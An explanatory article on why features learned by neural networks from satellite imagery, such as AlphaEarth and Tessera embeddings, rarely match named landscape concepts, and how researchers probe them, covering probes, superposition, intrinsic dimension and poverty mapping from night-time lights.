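# Why neural-network features from satellite imagery are hard to match to named landscape concepts, and how researchers probe them

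## How a network turns a satellite image into features

Earth-observation satellites measure the light that the land reflects. Researchers use neural networks to turn those measurements into estimates of things such as household wealth, land cover and crop yield. A neural network is a long sequence of simple calculations whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples. Partway through, the network reduces each image, or each pixel, to a list of numbers called features, and a short formula at the end converts them into a prediction. A concept is a thing or property that people have a name for, such as a road, a wetland, canopy height or the water content of leaves. The features predict well, but researchers usually don't know which concept, if any, a given feature stands for.

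### What a pixel holds

Each pixel in a satellite image holds one number per spectral band, or range of wavelengths. Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites, records 13 bands. According to the United States Geological Survey, four of them (blue, green, red and near-infrared) have pixels 10 metres across. Six more have 20-metre pixels and help assess vegetation, snow and moisture stress, and three have 60-metre pixels and are used mainly to correct for the atmosphere. After that correction, the number in each band is a reflectance, the fraction of incoming sunlight at those wavelengths that the surface reflects. A country road six metres wide is narrower than a 10-metre pixel, so any pixel that covers it mixes the road's reflectance with that of the verge.

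Long before neural networks, remote-sensing scientists combined bands into indices. The best known is the normalized difference vegetation index, or NDVI. Chlorophyll absorbs most visible light, while the cell structure of a leaf strongly reflects near-infrared light, so the gap between the two grows with the amount of green leaf. NASA's *Measuring Vegetation (NDVI & EVI)* gives the formula, written here with red as the visible band:

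$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{NIR} - \text{red}}{\text{NIR} + \text{red}}$$

A pixel that reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 8% of red light has an NDVI (the difference between the two divided by their sum) of 0.42 / 0.58, or about 0.72. That is within the range of 0.6 to 0.8 that NASA gives for temperate and tropical rainforest. Bare soil that reflects 30% and 25% has an NDVI of 0.09, and NASA gives values of 0.1 and below for rock, sand and snow. NDVI saturates over very dense forest, but we know what it measures because its formula was designed to detect leaves. A network's features aren't designed this way, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one measures, if anything.

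### From pixels to features

The older satellite models are mostly convolutional networks. In a simple example, the input is a patch of five by five pixels in the red band only, showing a field with reflectance 0.1 crossed from top to bottom by a pale road one pixel wide with reflectance 0.3. A filter is a small grid of weights, in this case three by three, with −1, 2, −1 in each row. To compute the convolution, the network places the filter over one corner of the patch, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds the nine products. It then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the patch.

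The sum is 1.2 where the filter is centred on the road and −0.6 one pixel to either side. The next step, called ReLU (for rectified linear unit), replaces every negative number with zero, which leaves 1.2 down the middle of the map and zeros elsewhere. These values are the filter's activations. Without a nonlinear step such as ReLU, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Pooling then averages the nine activations into one number, 0.4, which is a feature.

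The same filter yields zero over an empty field. It also yields zero over a road that runs from left to right, because the pixels within each row are equal and the weights cancel, so the network needs another filter for such roads. A pale, dry stream bed of the same shape would also give 0.4, which is part of why features are hard to name.

Real networks have filters that span all the bands, often hundreds per layer, and the layers are stacked so that later filters operate on the activation maps of earlier ones. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, example by example, to reduce the error of the final prediction, without rewarding any filter for matching a named concept.

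The last step, the linear readout, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For example, a patch might have feature values of 0.4 for vertical lines, 0 for horizontal lines and 0.1 for green vegetation. If the corresponding weights are 120, 120 and −20 and the constant is 4, the readout predicts 48 + 0 − 2 + 4 = 50 metres of road, which is right for a patch 50 metres across.

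Most of the newest models are transformers, which split the input into pieces, such as squares of an image or observations of one pixel on successive dates. Each layer updates every piece with a weighted mixture of all the others, using weights that depend on the pieces' content. The output is again a list of features, which a readout can use in the same way.

Filters can produce useful features without being trained. Rolf, Proctor and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery*, built a system called MOSAIKS whose filters are small patches cut at random from the satellite images. They slid each patch over 100,000 roughly one-kilometre-square images of the United States, applied a nonlinear step and averaged the results, as in the toy example. This gave 8,192 features per image, to which they fitted one linear readout per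 task. The readouts predicted forest cover with an R² of 0.91, night-time lights with 0.85 and total road length with 0.53. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A standard 18-layer convolutional network, trained separately and in full for each of seven tasks, scored on average only 0.04 higher.

### Embeddings, directions and probes

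The embedding of an image or pixel is its whole list of features. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per feature. Each position in the list is a dimension. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of dimensions, such as "0.8 times the third plus 0.6 times the ninth", and a single dimension is the simplest case. The weights of a linear readout also define a direction.

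Embeddings have recently become products that users download in place of the images. In *Earth Embeddings*, Stewart, Fang and colleagues (2026) divide those made from imagery into patch embeddings, which have one list of numbers for each tile, often kilometres wide, and pixel embeddings, which have one list for each pixel. The lists range from 64 numbers per pixel for AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model, and 128 for Tessera, an academic counterpart, to 768 or more for many patch products and 8,192 for the American version of MOSAIKS.

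A probe is a simple model that predicts a concept from the features of a frozen network, that is, one whose weights no longer change. In the linear case the probe computes

$$\hat{z} = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the embedding, $\hat{z}$ is the estimate of the concept (metres of road, say), and the weights $w$ and constant $b$ come from fitting to places where the answer is known. For a yes-or-no concept a further function squeezes the result into a probability. Mechanically this is just another readout. The difference is one of purpose, since the person who fits a probe wants to learn about the embedding and has little interest in the predictions.

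Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, suggests that the first such studies were perhaps two from 2015 on word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words. At about the same time, Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for computer vision in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They pointed out that linear probes do better on deeper layers, even though a deeper layer never contains more information about the image than the layer before it. The network rearranges the information in the image without adding to it. Any information a layer holds about roads was already in the pixels, so a linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum of the layer's values is enough to extract it.

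### Three meanings of "this network encodes roads"

The claim that a network encodes roads may mean that road length can be recovered from its embedding, that roads are localised in a identifiable dimension or direction of that embedding, or that the model uses roads to make its prediction. Researchers switch between these meanings, although each requires different evidence.

To show that a concept is recoverable from a network's features, a probe must work on places it was not fitted to. Those places should be far from the ones used for fitting, because nearby places resemble each other (spatial autocorrelation) and a probe can score well merely by matching neighbours. The score should also be compared with a baseline. Belinkov describes two checks: fitting the same probe to a randomised copy of the network, and fitting it to scrambled labels, which it can get right only by memorising.

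The MOSAIKS result shows why the first check matters. Patches cut at random yield an R² of 0.53 for road length, so the same score from a trained network on the same images is no evidence that it learned anything about roads. The problem is general because, with enough random features, a weighted sum can reproduce almost any reasonably smooth quantity. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) started from this known mathematical result in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* and simulated data generated by two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 features, as well as it did from a trained one.

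Every linear probe returns a direction, so finding one is little evidence that a concept is "localised". To claim that roads lie along a direction, researchers must show that places with high values along it have roads on a reference map (a published map used as ground truth), that places with low values do not, that values are not just as high for rooftops or quarries, and that all this holds in another region.

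Kutluozen and colleagues add a test that reverses the probe, predicting the features from the concept. In their simulation with 1,024 features, the hidden numbers accounted for about 99% of the variation in the features of a network trained under a penalty on large weights, and about 20% in an untrained one, although the ordinary probe scored close to 1 on both. Six real vision transformers, tested on synthetic scenes, had more of this structure than a random network but fell well short of the ideal. The backward score for roads alone would be low even in a good case, because an embedding also reflects everything else in the scene, so Kutluozen and colleagues compute a ceiling to allow for that. The test is still a useful check on the ordinary probe, because a concept can be perfectly readable from an embedding yet account for little of what it contains.

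A probe cannot establish that a network uses a piece of information, because that is a claim about cause. The clearest demonstration comes from older language models. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one network trained on this data with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks were built on. Satellite models often start from ready-made weights too, so a model that estimates wealth could easily contain information about roads that has no effect on its estimates.

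To show that a model uses information about roads, researchers have to intervene. In a method called ablation, they remove the direction associated with roads from the embedding, or paint the roads out of the image, and check whether the prediction changes more than it does after a random removal of the same size. Embedding products make no predictions until someone fits a model to them, so the test only shows whether that particular model uses the information.

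The 2021 Dixie Fire in California illustrates all three claims. In *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, Young and Keshav (2026) examined Tessera embeddings of the burned area. The burn scar is visible when the embeddings are drawn as a map, so the fire is recoverable, but none of the 128 dimensions corresponds to it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Of its 1,024 directions, they found 32 that together mark burned ground, and only after the fire. When they subtracted those 32, a linear probe for burned ground lost 19 percentage points of accuracy. Subtracting 32 random directions had no measurable effect.

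That is good evidence that information about the fire is localised in a small family of directions. But it is evidence only that the probe uses those directions, and Young and Keshav trained the probe to find burns. Finding out whether a carbon-accounting model depends on the same directions would require another ablation, on that model.

### Why anyone wants names

In a 2026 article that Young and Keshav quote, Klemmer and colleagues list interpretability among three open research gaps for these products: "We don't know which part of an Earth embedding represents a given ground condition". They add that the embedding may not capture such conditions at all. Many users manage without knowing, because a map that agrees with field data is useful whatever its inputs mean. Such agreement may be all anyone needs for a one-off map of a well-surveyed region.

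Trust becomes a problem when each decision has to be justified individually. Young and Keshav mention compliance with deforestation rules, where a landowner can reasonably ask for the basis of the decision on a particular plot. Researchers also want to interpret features for scientific insight. In *Harvesting AlphaEarth*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026) predicted American corn yields by county, once from AlphaEarth's features and once from conventional inputs such as spectral indices, temperature and rainfall. In the conventional model, an index of leaf chlorophyll was more important than NDVI and the raw bands, a result an agronomist can reason about. The AlphaEarth model relied far more on the dimension labelled A05 than on any other, for reasons nobody could explain.

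Naming features might also help researchers anticipate when a model will fail in a new region. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. An embedding dimension that correlates with deciduous forest where the labels were collected may correlate with irrigated cropland elsewhere, and a forest model would then map crops as trees. An automatic check for unfamiliar inputs could miss the error because the dimension's values would resemble those in the training data.

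Ma and colleagues fitted corn-yield models in the eastern part of the US Corn Belt and applied them in the western part. Models using conventional inputs had an R² of 0.66, while those using AlphaEarth's features had an R² of 0.02, although the two had performed about equally well when the training data covered both parts. For soybean models fitted in the United States and applied in Argentina, the R² was 0.27 with conventional inputs and −2.13 with AlphaEarth's features, which is far worse than guessing the average. But AlphaEarth's features transferred better than conventional inputs (0.43 against 0.21) when models of county tillage practices were fitted in the west and applied in the east. The comparison does not prove that the features' lack of names caused the failures. Ma and colleagues suspect that the embeddings absorbed local information during training, from elevation and gravity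 data and from geolocated Wikipedia articles. They could see that the eastern and western embeddings differed, but because the 64 numbers in each embedding are unnamed, they could not say how.

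## Why features do not come with names

Nobody assigns meanings to AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions, and training does not produce such meanings as a by-product. Two of the five reasons come from the mathematics of networks. The other three come from how things are arranged on the ground, what a satellite can measure, and the categories people use.

### Training does not fix the axes

Suppose a network describes a patch with two features, 0.8 for roads and 0.2 for vegetation, and a readout with weights 3 and −1 turns them into a wealth score. The score is 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2. Now rotate the feature space by 45 degrees. The patch moves to (0.42, 0.71), and if we rotate the weights by the same angle they become (2.83, 1.41). The score is 1.2 + 1.0, which is again 2.2. The same holds for every patch and every angle. If $R$ is a rotation matrix, $x$ the features and $w$ the weights, then

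$$(Rw)\cdot(Rx) = w^\top R^\top R\,x = w\cdot x$$

because $R^\top R$ is the identity. After the rotation, one feature is 0.71 times roads minus vegetation and the other is 0.71 times their sum. Neither has a name, but the predictions are identical, and so is the training error. The usual penalty on large weights doesn't help either, since the squared weights add up to 10 in both versions.

One might hope that the images themselves would reveal the right axes. Researchers call this goal unsupervised disentanglement: learning, without labels, a representation in which each feature follows one underlying factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that it is impossible in general. Suppose that independent hidden factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ generate the images. Whenever there are at least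 two factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ (almost everywhere)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u)\ \text{ for all } u.$$

The left condition means that changing any one factor changes every scrambled factor. The right condition means that the scrambled factors have exactly the same statistics as the originals. The same collection of images could therefore come from either $z$ or $f(z)$, and an algorithm that separates one set of factors must mix up the other set.

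A rotation alone can mix independent factors that have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and keep them independent. Factors with other distributions must first be converted to Gaussian scores, then rotated and converted back. For example, suppose road density and tree cover are independent, and we express each as a percentile rank. A place at the 90th percentile for roads and the 50th for trees has Gaussian scores of 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, which convert back to the 82nd percentile on both new factors. Across all places, the new factors are still independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both roads and trees.

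Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images of objects. How well a model separated the factors depended more on its random starting weights and tuning settings than on the method, and there seemed to be no way to pick out the good models without labels.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real landscapes have structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same team, points out that the structure of real data may favour some solutions over others. Labels also narrow the possibilities. According to *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), a network trained on ordinary classification can recover the hidden variables up to a linear transformation, under idealised assumptions. A linear probe could then find every variable even if no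 single dimension matched any of them.

Inside a network, rotating the features can change the result, because ReLU acts on each feature separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because the order of these steps matters, the network's own axes differ from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. It gives the filters of convolutional networks as an example, and the running list of values passed between transformer layers as a counterexample. An experiment in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this explanation. When activation functions (steps such as ReLU) singled out a different set of directions, the activations clustered around those directions instead.

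Whether features match named concepts can depend heavily on the choice of axes, as an older experiment on photographs shows. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) examined the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that they had trained to recognise types of scene. They compared the regions where each filter responded most strongly with the outlines of up to 1,197 labelled concepts, and counted a match if the overlap exceeded 4% of the area the two covered together. After a random rotation of the 256 features, the number of distinct concepts with a matching feature fell by 80%. Accuracy barely changed. When the team retrained the later layers of such a network, it reached 51.7% with rotated features and 51.9% with the original ones.

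AlexNet's axes did carry meaning, though the 4% threshold is low, and accuracy alone would not have revealed it. Embeddings made by averaging ReLU activations may keep some of this meaning, but there is less reason to expect it in embeddings taken from a transformer. AlphaEarth scales every embedding to length 1, which doesn't favor any particular axes because rotation preserves length. Tessera's training pushes its dimensions to be uncorrelated, but features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance stay that way under any rotation.

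### More concepts than dimensions

Even a network with meaningful axes may have fewer axes than concepts. For example, a two-dimensional embedding might have to represent three concepts that rarely share a patch: runways, salt pans and orchards. The network can give them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for runways, (−0.5, 0.87) for salt pans and (−0.5, −0.87) for orchards. The dot product of the embedding with a concept's direction, passed through ReLU, gives the readout for that concept.

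| The patch contains | Embedding | Runway reading | Salt pan reading | Orchard reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Salt pan | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Runway and salt pan | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A patch containing only a runway gives −0.5 on each of the other two directions, and ReLU sets these false readings to zero. If a patch contains two of the concepts, each reads at half strength, and if it contains all three, they cancel out. This hardly matters if such patches almost never occur. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It makes the dimensions polysemantic, which means each one responds to several unrelated concepts. The first dimension is positive for runways and negative for both salt pans and orchards, while the second is positive for salt pans and negative for orchards. Rotating the axes cannot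 fix this, because two axes cannot line up with three directions.

Elhage and colleagues worked out when a network adopts such an arrangement. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of numbers, which stood for concepts, into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each concept was absent with some fixed probability and had its own importance in the training error. Without ReLU, the error behaves roughly like

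$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the direction assigned to concept $i$ and $I_i$ is its importance. The left-hand sum is the cost of leaving concepts out, and the right-hand sum is the cost of interference between directions that are not perpendicular. In this linear case an extra concept never repays the interference it causes, so the network keeps only as many concepts as it has dimensions. ReLU changes the balance because it deletes negative interference when only one concept is present.

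The number of concepts a network stores also depends on how rare they are. Given five concepts and two dimensions, a network with ReLU stored only the two most important concepts when all five were usually present. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition. It requires more useful concepts than dimensions, concepts that are seldom present, and a nonlinear step that filters out the interference between them. A space with many dimensions can hold many more concepts this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

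Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. In satellite images, runways meet the requirement of rarity, but greenness, elevation and temperature do not, because they have a value at every pixel. We might therefore expect superposition for rare objects and something closer to ordinary statistical averaging for the broad gradients, but this is an inference from toy networks.

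The dimensions of real Earth embeddings look polysemantic. Benson and colleagues compared AlphaEarth with published maps whose classes they had sorted into 20 groups, such as water and cropland. For each dimension, they computed how often a random pixel of a class had a higher value than a random pixel outside it. They counted 65% or more as a match, and also 35% or less, because a dimension can be low where the class is present. The median dimension matched 12 of the 20 groups. When they replaced the 64 dimensions with principal components, which are rotated axes ordered by how much variation each captures, the median component still matched 9.

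This does not prove superposition, because an arbitrary rotation would also produce mixed dimensions, and principal components are only one way to rotate them back. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which polysemantic features arose from noise, or from a penalty that favours sparse activations, even though there were enough dimensions.

A shortage of dimensions can also do more damage than mixing. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, proved that if a network has fewer dimensions than the number of hidden variables the classification task depends on, its best possible representation is generally a nonlinear distortion of those variables. In simulations where labels depended on eight independent variables, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones at two, four and six dimensions, and both were nearly perfect from eight dimensions upwards. A linear probe on a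 network that is too narrow may therefore fail to recover a concept exactly, even if the network records something about it.

### How many dimensions an embedding uses

Embeddings vary in fewer independent ways than they have entries. Their intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe how they vary around a given point. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two coordinates locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2.

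One way to estimate it is to look at how neighbours are spaced. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a sheet and eight times as many in a solid. In high dimensions most neighbours therefore lie near the outer edge. With $R_j$ as the distance to the $j$th nearest neighbour, a standard estimate is

$$\hat{d} = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{R_k}{R_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

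If the typical neighbour lies at about 90% of the distance to the outermost one, the average logarithm is about 0.1 and the estimate is about 10.

Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations*, applied this formula and three others to a range of models. For AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions, this formula gave 7.8, and the full set of estimates ranged from 4.7 to 9.5. The same formula gave 16.3 for a 50-layer convolutional network with 2,048 features, and about 2 for SatCLIP, which computes 256 features from latitude and longitude alone. Making an embedding longer had little effect; going from 64 to 512 features raised the estimate for a model called RCF only from 5.6 to 6.3.

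These figures are rough. One of the four methods, which compares angles instead of distances, gave 6.4 for the 2,048-feature network and 0.9 for a version limited to red, green and blue light. The 0.9 is hard to take literally. A separate analysis of the contiguous United States, *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026), put AlphaEarth's average at 10.4. The estimates were highest along mountain fronts and in transitions between biomes, and lowest on the Great Plains.

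All the estimates are far below 64, so near any given place most of AlphaEarth's dimensions must change together rather than independently. A low intrinsic dimension is still compatible with superposition, so these estimates do not show that about ten concepts are enough to describe an embedding. In the example with runways, salt pans and orchards, patches that contain only one of the three lie along three separate lines from the origin. Around almost any such patch the intrinsic dimension is 1, although the example has three concepts and two dimensions.

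### Things that occur together

Roads and buildings tend to appear in the same places. In a set of 1,000 image patches, 475 might have both, 475 neither, 25 only roads and 25 only buildings. A feature that detects buildings perfectly and does not respond to roads will agree with a road map in 950 patches, so it could be mistaken for a road detector with 95% accuracy. A researcher who reports only the overall score will miss this, because the mistake shows up only in the 50 patches that contain one but not the other, where the feature is always wrong about roads.

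The same problem arises in training. If only 5% of examples distinguish roads from buildings, treating them as one thing raises a network's training error only slightly. Elhage and colleagues observed this in their toy networks. When a network lacked room to represent two correlated concepts $a$ and $b$ separately, it stored the combination $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and discarded the difference between them. In one experiment with three correlated pairs and two dimensions, the network merged every pair when each was present in more than about a quarter of the examples, but kept all six concepts distinct when each pair was present in less than about 5%. By analogy, a satellite model might learn a direction for "built-up" but none that separates roads from buildings.

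Dimensions also look more polysemantic than they are because some landscape concepts occur together. Benson and colleagues note that peat soils occur with wetlands, and valleys with riverside forest. A dimension that responded only to wetlands would still match a peat map. Some of the 12 groups that a typical AlphaEarth dimension matches may therefore reflect geography rather than mixing in the network.

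Spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other, makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 labelled pixels from five fields, three of wheat and two of maize. Pixels within a field are nearly identical, so there are effectively only five observations. If each of 64 dimensions were randomly high or low across each field, with both equally likely, each dimension would have a 1 in 16 chance of separating the crops perfectly (1 in 32 of being high on wheat and low on maize, plus 1 in 32 of the reverse). On average, four of the 64 would appear to identify wheat perfectly. Adding more pixels from the same fields would not reduce that number.

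Benson and colleagues measured how far this resemblance extends in AlphaEarth. For each dimension, they used the semivariance (half the average squared difference between pixels a given distance apart) to find the distance at which the correlation between pixels drops to about 0.37. For the median dimension, that distance was 1,240 kilometres, and only 9% of the variation occurred within patches 640 metres wide. Most dimensions therefore vary mainly between distant regions, as do climate, soils, farming calendars and building styles. Any of these can correlate with such a dimension, and a study confined to a few regions is unlikely to show which one matters.

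### Different ground, same signal

Some distinctions between landscapes are missing from the network's input. In the previous section's example, dense vegetation reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 8% of red, while bare soil reflects 30% and 25%. A pixel that is half dense wood and half bare ploughed field would therefore reflect 40% and 16.5%. A pixel evenly covered by thin pasture could have the same reflectances, so the two would be identical in these bands, with an NDVI of 0.42. Pixels that straddle a boundary are common at a resolution of 10 metres.

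The same ambiguity arises in uniform vegetation. A canopy's darkness in red light depends on how many leaves it has and how much chlorophyll each leaf contains. A thin canopy of dark green leaves can therefore resemble a fuller canopy of paler ones.

*PiCo* (She, Blake and colleagues, 2026) writes image formation as $x' = \mathcal{F}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the physical state of the ground and the viewing conditions, and the embedding as $\mathcal{E}(x')$. If two states give the same signal, so that $\mathcal{F}(\theta_1) = \mathcal{F}(\theta_2)$, then $\mathcal{E}$ returns the same embedding for both, however large the network is and however long it trains. If the signals are close but not identical, a network could in principle separate them, but noise from the atmosphere and the instrument may be larger than the difference.

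Further measurements can distinguish land covers that look alike in a single image. A ploughed field and a pasture change differently over the seasons, and radar responds to structure that optical bands miss. Tessera uses both kinds of information, summarising a year of optical and radar observations of each pixel. One study found that restricting models to red, green and blue light made them less sensitive to the dry matter in leaves, and harmed estimates of dry vegetation and bare ground more than estimates of green vegetation.

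A model can use context to infer properties its input images don't measure directly, which can make its features harder to interpret. AlphaEarth was trained partly by reconstructing climate records, elevation and laser measurements of vegetation, but its released embeddings are computed only from optical and radar images. Any information they contain about canopy height is therefore inferred from how tall the vegetation was in similar-looking places during training. A feature that tracks canopy height well in one region might represent a forest type that happens to be tall there.

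### Categories that do not fit

To name a feature, researchers need a list of names and a map of where each applies, and both are imperfect. Land-cover maps typically have a single class for forest, although foresters distinguish many types. Maps also differ in how they define the same class. If the threshold for forest is 10% tree cover on one map and 30% on another, land with 20% is forest only on the first, so a feature that follows tree cover exactly cannot agree with both.

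Benson and colleagues used 14 categorical maps that partly contradict each other, so they sorted similar classes into 20 groups by hand. The maps also date from different years (one is from 2021, while the embeddings are from 2024), and their resolution ranges from less than a metre for roads to 500 metres for the coarsest land-cover grid. A single cell of that grid assigns one class to 2,500 ten-metre pixels, whatever they contain. Such errors can make the wrong feature score higher. If a map is wrong in 20% of its pixels, a feature that follows the true land cover perfectly scores 80%, while one that matches the map, including its mistakes, scores 100%.

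A feature may also respond to a real pattern that isn't on the list. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a filter matching a recognisable concept will score poorly if the concept is missing from their labelled images. Even when a filter does match, the choice of words is partly arbitrary. One AlexNet filter was automatically labelled "crosswalk", but human raters had described it as "horizontal lines". In satellite data, a feature could respond to ground that stays wet for two weeks after snowmelt and then greens up quickly. This pattern can be described in a sentence and might be useful to a hydrologist, but if no land-cover map shows it, an automatic comparison with existing maps would find no match for the feature.

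### What better methods could change

The arbitrary choice of axes is the easiest problem to get around, because researchers don't have to examine individual axes. If a rotation moves the direction that corresponds to roads, they can still find it with a probe trained on good labels. Finding the directions without labels is harder. *DSReg* (2026) specifies that, for Gaussian factors, this requires an observable signal that changes when the factors are rotated, since their distribution does not change.

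Zhou and Klindt found one set of conditions under which each dimension corresponds to exactly one hidden variable. The variables and features must be non-negative, training must favour small activations, and there must be as many dimensions as variables. The result held under moderate departures from some of their statistical assumptions but degraded substantially when the hidden variables could be negative. Nobody knows how many independent things a model of the whole land surface should record, so choosing a matching number of dimensions would be largely guesswork.

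Superposition is also partly reversible, and sparse autoencoders are the main method for trying to reverse it. Zhou and Klindt proved that sparse hidden variables can be recovered even when they outnumber the dimensions, provided that few are active at once and that the compression keeps different combinations distinct. In their simulations, a method that learned the directions without labels produced estimates that correlated at about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, but the correlation fell markedly as more became active. A typical patch of land has a climate, a soil, a slope and several kinds of cover at once, so recovery from Earth embeddings may be much less accurate.

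Researchers can reduce confusion between concepts that often appear together, such as roads and buildings, by sampling roads without buildings, holding out whole regions, or simulating scenes in which one property varies while the others stay fixed. These methods work only if the network represents the two concepts differently. If training merged them into one direction and discarded the difference, no later analysis of the embedding will recover it, and researchers have to train a new model on examples where one appears without the other.

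No method of analysis can recover a distinction that is absent from the measurements. Researchers then need another band, another date, a finer resolution or a different instrument. An algorithm also cannot settle whether land with 20% tree cover is forest. It can find places that share an unfamiliar pattern, but ecologists or agronomists then have to visit some of them, decide whether the pattern is worth naming and agree on its limits.

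## Predicting wealth from satellite images

Most figures on poverty come from household surveys, which poor countries often cannot afford to run. In *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016) reported that 14 African countries ran no survey between 2000 and 2010 that could be used to calculate a national poverty rate. They trained a convolutional network to estimate wealth from daytime satellite images. They also published pictures in which single filters seem to pick out towns, water and roads, although they had not trained the network to detect these features. The wealth estimates were good, but the pictures are weaker evidence than they appear to be that individual filters match these named features.

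### From night-time lights to wealth

A survey typically covers a few hundred villages, far too few to train a deep network from scratch. Jean and colleagues therefore trained their network mostly on a substitute for survey data, the brightness of each place at night, which satellites record everywhere and which roughly follows economic activity.

The network started with weights learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories such as "hamster" and "weasel". This gave it filters for edges and corners. The team then retrained it to estimate from a daytime image how bright the same place is at night. A companion paper, *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping* (Xie, Jean and colleagues, 2015), describes this step in detail. The team used more than 330,000 images, each covering about a square kilometre near a survey site in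 Africa. In 58% of them the ground was completely dark at night, so the team rebalanced the set and sorted brightness into three levels. The network chose the right level for 72% of the images held back for checking. Its last layer before the output computes 4,096 features for each of four overlapping quarters of the image, and averaging these features over the quarters gives the embedding.

For the last step the team ignored the brightness estimate and fitted a linear readout from the features to the survey results. They used ridge regression, which chooses the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

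$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the average wealth of village $i$, $x_i$ holds the average features of the images around it, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, 4,096 weights could fit a few hundred villages perfectly and then fail everywhere else.

The penalty also makes individual weights hard to interpret. Suppose two features are identical and the best total weight for them is 6. Ridge regression gives each a weight of 3, because 3² + 3² = 18 is less than 6² + 0² = 36. Similarly, if fifty correlated features all carry some information about roads, the readout spreads the weight for roads thinly over all fifty, and you can't tell how important roads are from any one of them.

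Jean and colleagues tested each country's readout on villages left out of the fitting. It explained between 55% and 75% of the variation in household assets across five countries, with the highest figure in Rwanda, and between 37% and 55% of the variation in household spending across four. They also shuffled the images among the villages 1,000 times, and no shuffled version predicted nearly as well. The features predicted better than the night lights used to train the network. For villages below the international poverty line, r² (the squared correlation between predicted and measured values) rose by only 0.04 on average, and for villages below three times the line it rose by 0.12. Jean and colleagues suggest that training on lights taught the network to detect things like roofing material and distance from a town, which vary with wealth even among villages that are equally dark at night.

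### What four filters prove

To find out what a filter responds to, Xie and colleagues ran the held-back images through the network and ranked them by the filter's average activation in each. They then examined the 25 top-activating images and marked where in each the filter responded most strongly. One filter's top images showed towns and another's showed roads. A third filter responded to farmland and other grid-like patterns. The fourth responded to water, plains and forests, which Xie and colleagues explain by the similar effect of all three on night-time light. Jean and colleagues published four comparable filters, for urban areas, non-urban areas, water and roads, and wrote that the model was "clearly able to discern semantically meaningful features".

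The pictures show that some filters respond strongly to roads or towns in some images, but they are little evidence about the other filters, because the four shown were illustrations picked for clarity. Four filters drawn at random would have been more informative. If only 47% of all the filters had clear names, four random draws would all have them about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so finding a clear name for each would be fair evidence that roughly half or more of all the filters have one. Learning how common such filters are would take something like Zhou and colleagues' comparison for AlexNet, which covered every filter in a layer.

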